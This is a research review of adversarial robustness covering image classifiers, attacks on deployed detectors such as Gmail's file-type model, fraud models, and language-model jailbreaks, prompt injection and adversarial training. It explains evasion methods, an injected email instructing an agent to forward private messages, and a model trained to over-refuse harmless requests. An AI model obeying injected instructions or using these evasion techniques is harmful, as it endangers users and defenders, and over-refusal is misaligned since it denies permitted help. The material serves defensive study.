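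Of the 184 matched networks, 94 have no published standard result for their exact architecture, so *VanillaBench* substitutes a related one, such as WideResNet-40-8 for WideResNet-70-16. On CIFAR-100, restricting the comparison to exact matches narrows the gap by 3.5 points but leaves only 10 of the 38 networks, which may not be typical. The work is a preprint, and some of its captions contradict its tables. One caption gives every robust CIFAR-10 network a clean accuracy below 64%, although the average in the tables is 87.5%.

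Averages over all entries also include many old networks. For the ten most robust networks in each ranking, the accuracy gap to the best standard model is 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under L∞, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. The gap is smallest on CIFAR-10, where most of the research happened, and much larger on the two datasets with more classes.

Robust accuracy on ImageNet has nevertheless improved. In 2020, the best PGD-trained checkpoint that Rice and colleagues found had 37.3% robust accuracy against PGD at 4/255. The top network in *VanillaBench*, a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse, has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy at the same budget. Its true robust accuracy is probably somewhat lower, since BPDA erased the gain from MeanSparse on both CIFAR datasets.

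An average over classes can also hide large losses. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, describes two studies in which adversarial training left some classes with much lower accuracy and robustness than others. In one of them, giving the weak classes more weight during training lowered overall performance. The survey gives no figures, so the size of the problem on current networks is unclear. With ten equally common classes, an average loss of 5.9 points could mean 5.9 points in every class, or 2 points in nine classes and 41 in the other. A developer can tell these cases apart by printing clean and robust accuracy for each class, which needs no extra attacks.

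### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable, and proved that it is for an artificial dataset. Each input in the dataset has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature might equal the label 90% of the time. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean very slightly on the label's side of zero.

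Suppose there are 3,072 weak features, centred at 0.054 for one label and −0.054 for the other. Each is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or 0.018. The average is therefore centred three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.108 can move all the weak features to the other label's centre, and a classifier that relies on them is then right 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.108 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time, with or without an attack.

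A more sophisticated classifier has the same problem. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it must follow the weak features in at least nine out of ten of the cases where the strong feature is wrong, which make up 10% of the data. After the attack, most inputs look exactly like those cases, with the strong feature pointing one way and the weak ones pointing the other. The classifier again follows the weak features, which are now wrong, so its robust accuracy can be at most 9%.

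*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) replies that the attack in this example does not produce proper adversarial examples. In the version with 3,072 weak features, the altered features typically favour the other label by odds of about 66 million to one, while the strong feature favours the original label by only nine to one. Anyone who knew how the data were generated would therefore change their answer. On this view, the classifier is also right to change its answer, and a better definition of an adversarial example removes the conflict.

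Which side is right depends on what determines the correct label. If it is the dataset's statistics, the reply succeeds. For photographs, people decide the label, and they may not notice the faint patterns that a standard classifier uses. The classifier then gains clean accuracy from patterns that an attacker can reverse without changing what anyone sees, which is the case Tsipras and colleagues had in mind. They also found that robust networks learn features closer to those people perceive. The invalid images on CIFAR-10 suggest that each side is partly right, since some attacks within the budget change what people see, but most do not.

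*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured real datasets and found that images from different classes lie well apart compared with the usual perturbation budgets. If every pair of images with different labels is more than 2ε apart, a rule that gives each point the label of the nearest image classifies all of them correctly, even after any change of up to ε. The paper concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in image classification is not intrinsic and attributed it to training methods.

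This shows that a suitable classifier exists for the images in the dataset, but not that anyone can find it from the training images alone, because the nearest-image rule requires the labels of the test images. The paper acknowledges that very similar images with different labels may exist but be too rare to appear in the test set.

The results support a middle position, that the conflict between clean and robust accuracy can be narrowed but has not been eliminated. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with more data improved on both measures, with clean accuracy rising from 87.1% to 93.7% and robust accuracy from 44.0% to 73.7%. Combining networks can also help. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of a standard classifier and a robust one, and reaches 83.1% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The most robust single network reaches 75.2% and 42.7%, so MixedNUTS is almost eight points better on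 clean images and less than one point worse under attack. The best standard CIFAR-100 model is still 13 points ahead of MixedNUTS in clean accuracy, and no one has yet closed that gap.

### Attacks outside the trained budget

Robust accuracy at 8/255 is a poor guide to how well a model resists an attacker who changes a few pixels completely. Twenty pixels are about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, but changing them fully can produce a perturbation with an L2 norm of 7.7, about 15 times the usual budget of 0.5. A person may still recognise the image easily.

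Test results for such changes also depend heavily on the attack used. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares several attacks that change only a few pixels. On the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 networks, the attacks σ-zero and PGD₀ left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images correctly classified as a stronger ensemble of attacks did.

Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness. The gap varied little among his ten models, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so it doesn't seem to come from a single outlier.

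### When a robust network is worth its cost

A developer choosing between a standard and a robust network has to weigh the errors that each makes on ordinary and attacked inputs. Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, C the clean accuracy that the robust network gives up, and R the accuracy it gains under attack. Suppose an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as an error on an ordinary one. The robust network is better when

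q · k · R > (1 − q) · C

which means when q is above C / (C + kR).

The best standard CIFAR-10 model has 99.5% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack, while the MeanSparse network has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The loss in clean accuracy, C, is therefore 5.9 points, and the gain under attack, R, is 75.28 points. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust network is the better choice only when attackers have altered more than 5.9 / 81.18, or 7.3%, of the inputs. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.08%, or about 8 inputs in 10,000.

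| Robust network | C | R | Threshold, equal costs | Threshold, attack errors cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, AutoAttack score | 5.9 | 75.3 | 7.3% | 0.08% |
| MeanSparse, after BPDA | 5.9 | 73.1 | 7.5% | 0.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 5.8 | 73.7 | 7.3% | 0.08% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.4 | 44.0 | 22% | 0.28% |

The correction to MeanSparse barely changes the threshold, and seven years of progress in training cut it by two-thirds, but the cost ratio matters far more than either. There is little reason to use a robust network in a photo-sorting service where a wrong label is a nuisance. A robust network may be worth using in a filter that faces a few attacks a day if each one is expensive.

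Some of the calculation's assumptions favour the robust network. It assumes every attack on the standard model succeeds, which is realistic for a white-box attacker but too pessimistic when the attacker must rely on transfer. It also assumes attackers stay within 8/255. If they instead changed a few pixels completely and the robust network kept, say, only 10% accuracy, the threshold at equal costs would rise from 7.3% to 37%.

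Adversarial training also helps much less than the robust accuracy score suggests when an attacker can try several images and needs only one to succeed. At 73.7% robust accuracy, the chance that at least one of three images succeeds is 60%, if the attempts are independent. The robust network is still an improvement, because the standard model would have failed on the first image.

Other assumptions work against the robust network. One is that the developer can use the 99.5% model, which may be too large or too slow. If the realistic alternative is a standard WideResNet-28-10 with 96.0% clean accuracy, C is only 2.3 points and the threshold at equal costs drops to about 3%.

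The formula also treats all classes alike. Suppose the robust network keeps 40% accuracy under attack on the class that loses 41 points of clean accuracy in the example. The threshold for that class is 51% if both kinds of error count equally. If that class matters most, as pedestrians might for a car's camera, the average of 7.3% is the wrong threshold to use.

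## Attacks on deployed systems, 2019–2026

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers of machine-learning systems use simple tricks, while researchers mostly study gradient-based attacks. Four of the six authors worked in industry, and the paper drew on systems that outsiders rarely see. If they are right, robust accuracy within a norm budget measures resistance to an attack that few deployed models face, and developers who give up clean accuracy to improve it may gain little.

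They also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% reported tests on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. One paper in five included experiments on a real machine-learning system.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" draws its main evidence from phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to collect passwords. A security company ran a commercial detector made of several image classifiers, each with its own task, such as recognising a logo or finding a login form. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Human analysts received the 9,174 pages that it could not classify with confidence. Two of the paper's authors went through about 4,600 of the screenshots, until they had found 100 that might be adversarial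 examples. The pages they set aside were just unfamiliar to the detector, for instance because a company had a new logo.

They then looked for the cause of the detector's uncertainty. Some pages used several methods, so the counts add up to more than 100.

| Method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
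| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Many of these methods stop text-recognition software from reading the company's name, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. None of them requires a gradient or access to the detector. They didn't always work. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that summarises attacks on AI systems, the pages evaded the model that compares logos, but other parts of the detector caught them.

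Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove how any particular page was made. Their sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it excludes pages that pushed the model to a confident wrong answer, as a gradient attack such as Carlini–Wagner with a high κ can do. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, avoided this problem by collecting messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months, but their sample includes only messages that recipients recognised and reported.

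The economic argument is stronger than the count of pages. To test a phishing page against this detector, an attacker would have to buy the company's product, put the page online and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist, whereas blurring a logo costs almost nothing. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a related point about malware in 2022, saying that computing an adversarial example was cheap for a criminal business but building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable watermark was expensive.

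Research papers often measure the effort of a black-box attack by the number of queries, which can be misleading, as a 2021 contest showed. Entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors, and they could see only each detector's score. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team of two relied on detailed knowledge of HTML and finished on the last of the 42 days, partly because it chose to wait and watch its rivals. The person who used 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. The team that made 9,982 queries had automated them, so its attack may have taken the least human effort.

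### Incidents that practitioners have met

The best-known bypass of a commercial malware detector didn't need gradients either. In July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that they could get most of the malware they tried past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a machine-learning model, by adding text from a video game. They had studied the product closely and found that its model strongly favoured files resembling that game. The added text did not change what the malware did. Like the 2013 attack on PDF detectors, the bypass only added content that the model associated with legitimate files.

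The people who bypassed Cylance were researchers, as in many well-known cases. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the US research organisation MITRE. One objection it raises is that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice, so it is unclear who else would want to carry them out. News reports also contain few cases. In August 2022, the AI Incident Database held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. Apruzzese and his co-authors found two results when they searched it for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

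Companies don't publish every attack, so Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but their descriptions mostly concerned something else:

| What the 24 described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |
| A data breach | 6 |
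| Another ordinary security problem, such as a botnet | 4 |
| Evasion of a model | 3 |
| Poisoning of a model | 2 |

Two of the three evasion reports concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third involved job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. In answer to a later question, another respondent described users who carried out a black-box query attack by hand, trying different comments to learn what triggered the site's spam and abuse filters and then telling each other.

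These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, and the sample could be biased in either direction. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through online groups, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so the respondents may have been unusually interested in attacks. But only 28.7% claimed any knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and the others might not have recognised an attack. A company that finds malware on its network can't easily tell whether the attacker used a gradient-based method or guessed and got lucky.

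*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, repeats the claim, citing earlier work, that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. It adds that attackers don't have a deployed detector's parameters and that outsiders cannot normally query it. Both points hold for a closed system whose parts are all secret.

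### The file-type classifier in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines Gmail's malware detection system, one part of which was public. Gmail receives too many attachments to run its most thorough malware scanners on all of them, so it first compares each file with signatures of known malware. If nothing matches, it identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner built for that type, such as one for PDFs. This routing depends partly on the public component, a neural network called Magika that recognises file types.

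Magika classifies files by type, not by whether they are dangerous, but its output can determine which scanner checks a file. If it misclassifies a malicious PDF as another type, the file may go to a scanner that wasn't designed to detect malicious PDFs. The attacker then doesn't have to defeat the PDF scanner, which would be much harder. Magika's developers had said publicly that they hadn't designed it to resist attacks.

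Google had also published the Magika weights that Gmail used, which gave everyone white-box access to one component of an otherwise closed system. An attacker could download the model, compute its gradients and test altered files without querying Google.

Nasr and his co-authors used a modified version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack first developed against language models. Bytes, like words, can't change by tiny amounts, so the attack uses the gradient only to shortlist promising replacements. It then tries a batch of them and keeps the one that most increases the chance of an error. The perturbation budget limits how many bytes can change, which makes this an L0 attack.

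They tested it on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types Magika recognised. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of them. One reason is that Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, so five bytes are about 0.3% of its input.

Many of those altered files would no longer have opened. In a second test, on seven common formats including PDF, Word and ZIP, the attack could change only bytes that did not affect how the file worked. This restriction made the attack harder. It had to change 13 bytes to reach 90% success, but with more changes it succeeded on every format. Office files needed the most changes.

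The 90% success rate is for attacks on Magika alone. Nasr and colleagues report one demonstration against the whole pipeline. With Gmail's permission, they sent a malicious PDF between accounts they controlled, and it arrived. The attack worked only under certain conditions, because other rules in Gmail can override Magika, and those conditions also made the file less likely to open normally on some computers. Nobody has measured how often the attack would defeat the whole pipeline.

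The study is consistent with Apruzzese's account of what attackers had done, since Google's own researchers took part and no criminal is known to have used the method. But it weakens the argument that gradient attacks take too much effort to matter. The effort depends on what the defender has published, and here a standard attack on a small public model was probably easier than disguising malware from a specialised scanner.

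### Defending a model with public weights

Gmail could stop using Magika's published weights, but an attacker could still train substitute models and hope that an attack on them would also work on Gmail's. Nasr and his co-authors assumed the attacker knew Magika's design and training code and could collect similar data. They compared several ways of making the private model differ from the public one.

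| Defence | Result against transfer attacks |
|---|---|
| Retrain from a different random start | 35% success at 10 bytes with one substitute, and close to white-box success with many |
| Use a different architecture | Lower success with one substitute, higher with a varied set |
| Read different parts of the file | Much lower success with one substitute, above 90% with a large set |
| Adversarial training | Resists small changes, but nearly 100% success beyond the trained budget |
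| Train the public model to have different gradients from the private one | Lower success at first, but additional substitutes largely overcome it |
| Scramble the input with a secret key | 20% success at 50 bytes against 512 substitutes |

Several of these defences appeared effective against attacks developed on one substitute model but failed against attacks developed on many. An example that fools many different models is more likely to exploit something they share, so it is more likely to fool another. Testing with only one substitute would have missed weaknesses that an attacker could exploit with more computing time.

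Adversarial training was the only one of the six methods ruled out because it lowered clean accuracy too much. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training attack could change 10 bytes, which tripled the number of errors, and to below 90% when it could change 15, which increased errors more than tenfold. For a service the size of Gmail, even the smaller loss would affect millions of people.

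Unlike in the method of Mądry and colleagues, the training examples came from attacks on the fixed public model, so they did not adapt as the private model changed. Nasr and his co-authors treated the result as a baseline and didn't pursue it further. The result shows that this form of adversarial training was a poor choice for Gmail, but attacking the private model itself at every training update might have made it more robust, perhaps with a different loss of clean accuracy.

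The defence that Google deployed splits the 1,536 input bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with a secret key, using one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a multi-round cipher. The private model is trained to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker can copy everything except the key, but substitute models trained with other keys learn from differently scrambled bytes, so attacks on them transfer poorly to the private model.

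Full encryption would leave the network with little to learn from, because changing one bit of a file would change its whole block. Accuracy dropped significantly as the number of encryption rounds increased. One round preserved most of the accuracy and added less than a microsecond per file.

The protection applies only to transfer attacks. Someone who obtained the private weights and the key could attack the model directly, and someone who could query the live system often enough could search for errors without a substitute model. The model also makes more mistakes when an attacker changes many bytes at random.

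The figure of 20% at 50 bytes also needs careful interpretation, because a malware author has no reason to stop at 50 bytes. Nobody looks at the bytes, and many formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes. An attacker can also send several files and needs only one to get through. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that byte counts do not fully measure an attacker's effort, and they aimed only to ensure that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the pipeline.

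### Records that must stay valid

Changing a few bytes in a file can be harmless, but changing one number in a loan application can make the record impossible. Suppose someone borrows $10,000 at 1% a month for 36 months. The monthly instalment must be

10,000 × 0.01 × 1.01³⁶ / (1.01³⁶ − 1) = $332.14

If an attack raises the loan to $10,500 but leaves the instalment unchanged, a simple check would reject the record because the instalment should be $348.75. Applicants also control only some of the fields. They can misstate their income but cannot edit their credit bureau file.

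Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much such rules matter. They attacked the same neural networks in four ways, with the same budget each time:

- An ordinary attack ignored the rules.
- A filter then discarded the invalid records that this attack had produced.
- A second attack repaired the record after every step, for example by recalculating the instalment.
- A third attack did the same but changed only the fields a real attacker could control.

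They scored the networks by the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which is higher when a model ranks fraudulent records above legitimate ones. Accuracy would be misleading, because a model that labels every transaction legitimate is nearly always right. They also counted successful attacks, meaning valid records whose predicted label had changed. All figures are averages over three runs.

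| | Lending Club loans | IEEE-CIS online fraud | Sparkov simulated card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC, unaltered records | 0.308 | 0.433 | 0.626 |
| PR-AUC, rules ignored | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| PR-AUC, repaired at each step | 0.105 | 0.079 | 0.440 |
| PR-AUC, repaired and limited to the attacker's fields | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| Successful attacks left after filtering | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
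| Successful attacks, repaired at each step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Successful attacks, repaired and limited to the attacker's fields | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, the ordinary attack rarely produced valid records. A tester who ran it and then filtered out the invalid ones would have found about four successful attacks and might have called the model safe. An attack that followed the rules for valid records from the start found over 2,800.

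Restricting the attacker to certain fields increased the number of successes, apparently by preventing invalid changes that the repair step had missed. The repair step fixed the instalment but not every other rule, and only 73.2% of the changed predictions came from valid records. That implies about 2,829 changed predictions in all, almost the same as the 2,832.3 under the stricter attack. The restriction seems to have had little effect on this total because the applicant's own fields were enough to change the prediction.

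On IEEE-CIS, the same restriction nearly stopped the attack because the network relied heavily on fields that a fraudster cannot edit. Its PR-AUC under the most realistic attack was only 0.021 below its score on unaltered records, compared with a drop of 0.358 in the unconstrained test. A developer who trusted the unconstrained test might have spent heavily on a defence against changes that nobody could make.

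Filtering can also change which model looks best. Under Square Attack on IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked first and XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree model, ranked last. Filtering reversed the order. Zeng and colleagues correctly present this as evidence that the choice of protocol affects model selection, but the filtered ranking is weak evidence of robustness. When the ordinary gradient attack produced no valid records on IEEE-CIS, the neural network's filtered PR-AUC exactly matched its score on unaltered data. A filtered ranking may therefore mostly reflect performance on ordinary records.

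Adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC under the most realistic attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loan data, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. The first two results are higher than the undefended network's scores on unaltered records. The attack took only ten steps and was the same kind used in training, so a stronger attack might well lower the defended network's scores. The attack's budget was also set as a distance in rescaled feature values, which does not measure what a lie on an application would cost the applicant.

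Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, found a similar problem in network intrusion detection. They tested a decision-tree model trained with CatBoost on 1,000 records of network traffic. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack originally designed for images, caused the model to misclassify 81.8% of them. But the attack had put values as high as 247,739 into fields that can hold only 0 or 1. With corrections that kept those fields valid, the misclassification rate fell to 42.9%.

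Unrealistic tests can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it. Silva and colleagues built AURORA, a tool that scores robustness from 0 to 100 and greatly reduces the weight of invalid records in two of the score's three parts. When they ran only attacks that ignored the rules, the model's worst-case score was 73, which AURORA labels "robust". With attacks that produced valid records, the score was 13, or "not robust".

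Most of that difference came from A2PM, an attack made for tabular data, which made the model misclassify 89.2% of records. It took 0.17 seconds, while HopSkipJump had needed more than three minutes. Silva and colleagues warn against relying on the score of 73 because discounting bad attacks without adding good ones had made a weak model look strong.

Even the lower score may not reflect what a real intruder could do. AURORA checks that each field has a permitted value, but not that the fields are consistent with one another or that the altered traffic would still carry out the intrusion. The features of network traffic are closely linked, so some of A2PM's valid-looking records may be impossible to produce on a real network.

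### Testing the model and testing the system

Facebook's defences against spam have several layers, so a test of one model can leave out much of the system. According to Apruzzese and his co-authors, the first layer looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for unusual activity. The classifiers that examine a post's content, the usual targets in research papers, come last. A black-box attack that needs thousands of queries would probably trigger the first layer. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them, so being blocked gives them little guidance for the next attempt.

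A system can also fail when its model classifies correctly. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack that exploits the software that shrinks images for the classifier. The attacker prepares an image that becomes a different picture when shrunk. The classifier correctly labels the shrunken picture, but that label is wrong for the submitted image. The system would give this wrong answer even if the classifier's robust accuracy were perfect.

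The effect of a model's failure depends on the model's place in the system. Suppose signatures miss half of new malware, and a router model sends each remaining file to a scanner. The right scanner misses 2% of the malware it receives, and a wrong one misses 80%. With perfect routing, 1% of malicious files get through. If an attack fools the router 90% of the time, 36% get through. Reducing the router's failure rate to 20% lowers that to about 9%, which is still about nine times the rate with perfect routing. A developer needs the scanners' miss rates as well as the router's failure rate to calculate this.

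Tests of a whole system can also miss weaknesses, because a strong layer can hide a weak one. If other parts of the phishing detector catch every page that evades the logo model, a system-level test records no failures. The weakness appears only when someone removes or changes those other parts. Logs of past attacks are limited too, because they show only what attackers have tried so far. For example, logs of blurred logos could not have revealed that Magika would fail after a change of a few bytes.

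Testing a model separately also lets researchers find the cause of a failure and compare remedies. The PDF that reached a Gmail inbox proved that the weakness could matter in practice, but one delivered message was not enough to decide which of six defences to deploy. Nasr and his co-authors needed the 1,130 files and repeated attacks on Magika alone to decide that.

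## Robustness tests and adversarial training for language models, 2023–2026

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) attacks a language model by searching for a short string of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) and adding it to a harmful request to get the model to comply. Researchers later adapted the attack for Gmail's file-type classifier.

Researchers have no agreed norm for measuring changes to text. The number of words changed is a poor measure of the change in meaning, since inserting "not" can reverse an instruction, while translating it into French changes every word but keeps its meaning. Researchers can limit the attacker to a suffix of fixed length, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, too many to test them all. A standard run of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for effective suffixes, takes 500 steps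 with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one suffix.

Anyone can also attack a language model by hand, by rewording a request and reading the reply, whereas effective pixel changes to an image have to be computed.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get output that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this indirect prompt injection and counts jailbreaks as a direct form. Here "prompt injection" means only the indirect form.

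Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise new emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages to a stranger. Because forwarding email is an ordinary task, a model that refuses every harmful request might still follow the instruction. Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to prompt injection, and developers need to test for both.

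### Judging an open-ended answer

A language model's reply has no single correct wording, so testers cannot check it against a correct label as they can a classifier's output. Early jailbreak researchers often searched replies for set phrases. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the maximum reply length could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30%. Researchers had not agreed on a length, so readers could not compare results across papers.

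Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length of replies at 512 tokens and trained a language model to judge them. They also tested several judges on three kinds of text that are hard to classify: replies that begin with a refusal and then comply, harmless paragraphs, and harmful replies to a different request. Many existing judges did badly. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that the HarmBench judge agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does.

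Even a good judge can distort a low success rate. If 2 attacks in 100 succeed and the judge wrongly flags 3% of the harmless replies, the measured success rate will be about 5%. An automated search makes this worse because it keeps whatever the judge accepts. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and independent errors, a search that tries 500 prompts has a 99% chance of finding at least one false success. Missing real successes makes the model look safer than it is.

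### Four test tools

A static test set is a fixed collection of attack inputs that testers reuse on every model. The best-known tools differ in how much of the test is fixed in advance.

| Tool | What it tests | What stays fixed | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Any dialogue system, for many kinds of weakness | Most of the prompts | Detectors that analyse each reply |
| PyRIT | Generative systems, against goals the tester chooses | Only what the tester loads | Scoring methods the tester chooses |
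| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | The harmful behaviours, but not the attacks | A judge model, or a hash comparison for copyrighted text |
| AgentDojo | Agents' resistance to prompt injection | The tasks and the attacker's goals | Code that inspects what the agent did |

*garak* (2024) is modelled on Nmap, a program that scans networks by sending packets and analysing the responses. In garak, probes send prompts to a language model and detectors examine the replies. A basic scan is close to a static test and is useful for finding known weaknesses quickly.

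Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, built PyRIT to automate its work. According to *PyRIT* (2024), the team had used it in more than 100 operations, including tests of the Copilot assistants. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) notes that automation also helps testers repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely a failure is, since models can answer the same prompt differently each time.

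HarmBench lists 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images. Testers use attack methods that generate new prompts for each behaviour and, in some cases, for each model. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 methods against 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one method, although each method did poorly against at least one model. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones in the same family.

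*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests for agents, models that can use tools such as email or a bank account. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo needs no judge model because its code can check whether money moved or an email went out. Testers can insert any attack text at marked points in the data, but a tester who runs only AgentDojo's own attacks is using a static test set. Its developers described those attacks as relatively simple.

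### Training against token attacks

Mazeika and colleagues also adapted adversarial training to language models. Their method, R2D2, trains the model against GCG attacks, with the same worst-case objective as adversarial training for images. GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a seven-billion-parameter model, too long to start afresh at every update. R2D2 therefore maintains a pool of 180 attacks and keeps improving them as the model changes, an idea borrowed from "free" adversarial training.

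At each update, the method draws eight attacks from the pool and runs five more GCG steps on each. It then adjusts the model to reduce the sum of three losses:

L = −log(1 − P(harmful reply)) − log P(refusal) + ordinary training loss

The first term penalises the start of a harmful reply, which is the text GCG is designed to make likely. If that text's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the term falls from 0.69 to 0.01. The second term rewards a fixed refusal, and the third preserves ordinary conversation. Every 50 updates, the method resets a fifth of the pool of attacks to keep them varied.

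The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100 graphics cards, or 128 card-hours. Restarting GCG for all eight attacks at every update would have taken about 1,300 card-hours, at 20 minutes per attack.

After training, GCG succeeded against the model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a different model that had been among the most robust. Every attack that Mazeika and colleagues tried succeeded less often, but the drop was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which another language model rewrites the request. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, while a comparable model scored 6.5. The researchers concluded that the training largely preserved general performance.

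That conclusion was too generous. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, noticed that testers often used a model's chat format in safety tests but not in usefulness tests, even though real users always get the chat format. With it on, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests, especially short ones phrased like the harmful requests in its training data.

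### Training against changes to embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the slow search over tokens by attacking the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so the attack can follow a gradient and keep the norm of the change within a limit, much as PGD does on an image. Each attack takes ten steps, and the limit is 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. By their count of forward and backward passes, R2D2 needs 299 times as much computation as their method for a full training run.

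Most of the altered embeddings match no real token, so a user could never type them. Training on them still greatly reduced the success of GCG and of two other text attacks that write more natural prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. For a simplified linear model, it proves a bound on the error under text attacks that gets tighter as the embedding budget in training grows.

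*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies PGD to the activations between layers. *MixAT* (2025) combines text and embedding attacks by rewording a harmful request and then perturbing the embeddings of the new wording.

*MixAT* also compares the methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using 40 HarmBench behaviours. In the "any attack" column, a behaviour counts as a failure if at least one of seven kinds of attack succeeds. AutoAttack applies the same rule to images. The second column shows how many of 250 harmless requests the model answered. The activation method appears twice because its two versions protect ordinary behaviour with different loss terms.

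| Training | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | Rewording success | Any attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | – |
| R2D2 | 33.6% | 0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | $192 |
| Embeddings | 50.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% | $20 |
| Activations, KL version | 93.2% | 45.0% | 62.5% | 97.5% | $8 |
| Activations, SFT version | 38.4% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 52.5% | $8 |
| MixAT | 74.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | $11 |
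| MixAT with GCG | 56.4% | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | $80 |

R2D2 stopped every GCG attack on these 40 behaviours but still failed on most of them under some other attack. MixAT did much better, although its perfect score against rewording is less impressive because it trained on the same kind of rewording. Each of the 40 behaviours is worth 2.5 points, so small gaps in the table mean little. MixAT's developers also trained the embedding and activation models in the table. They had trouble tuning the activation method, and on another model they could not match the robustness of the version released by that method's developers.

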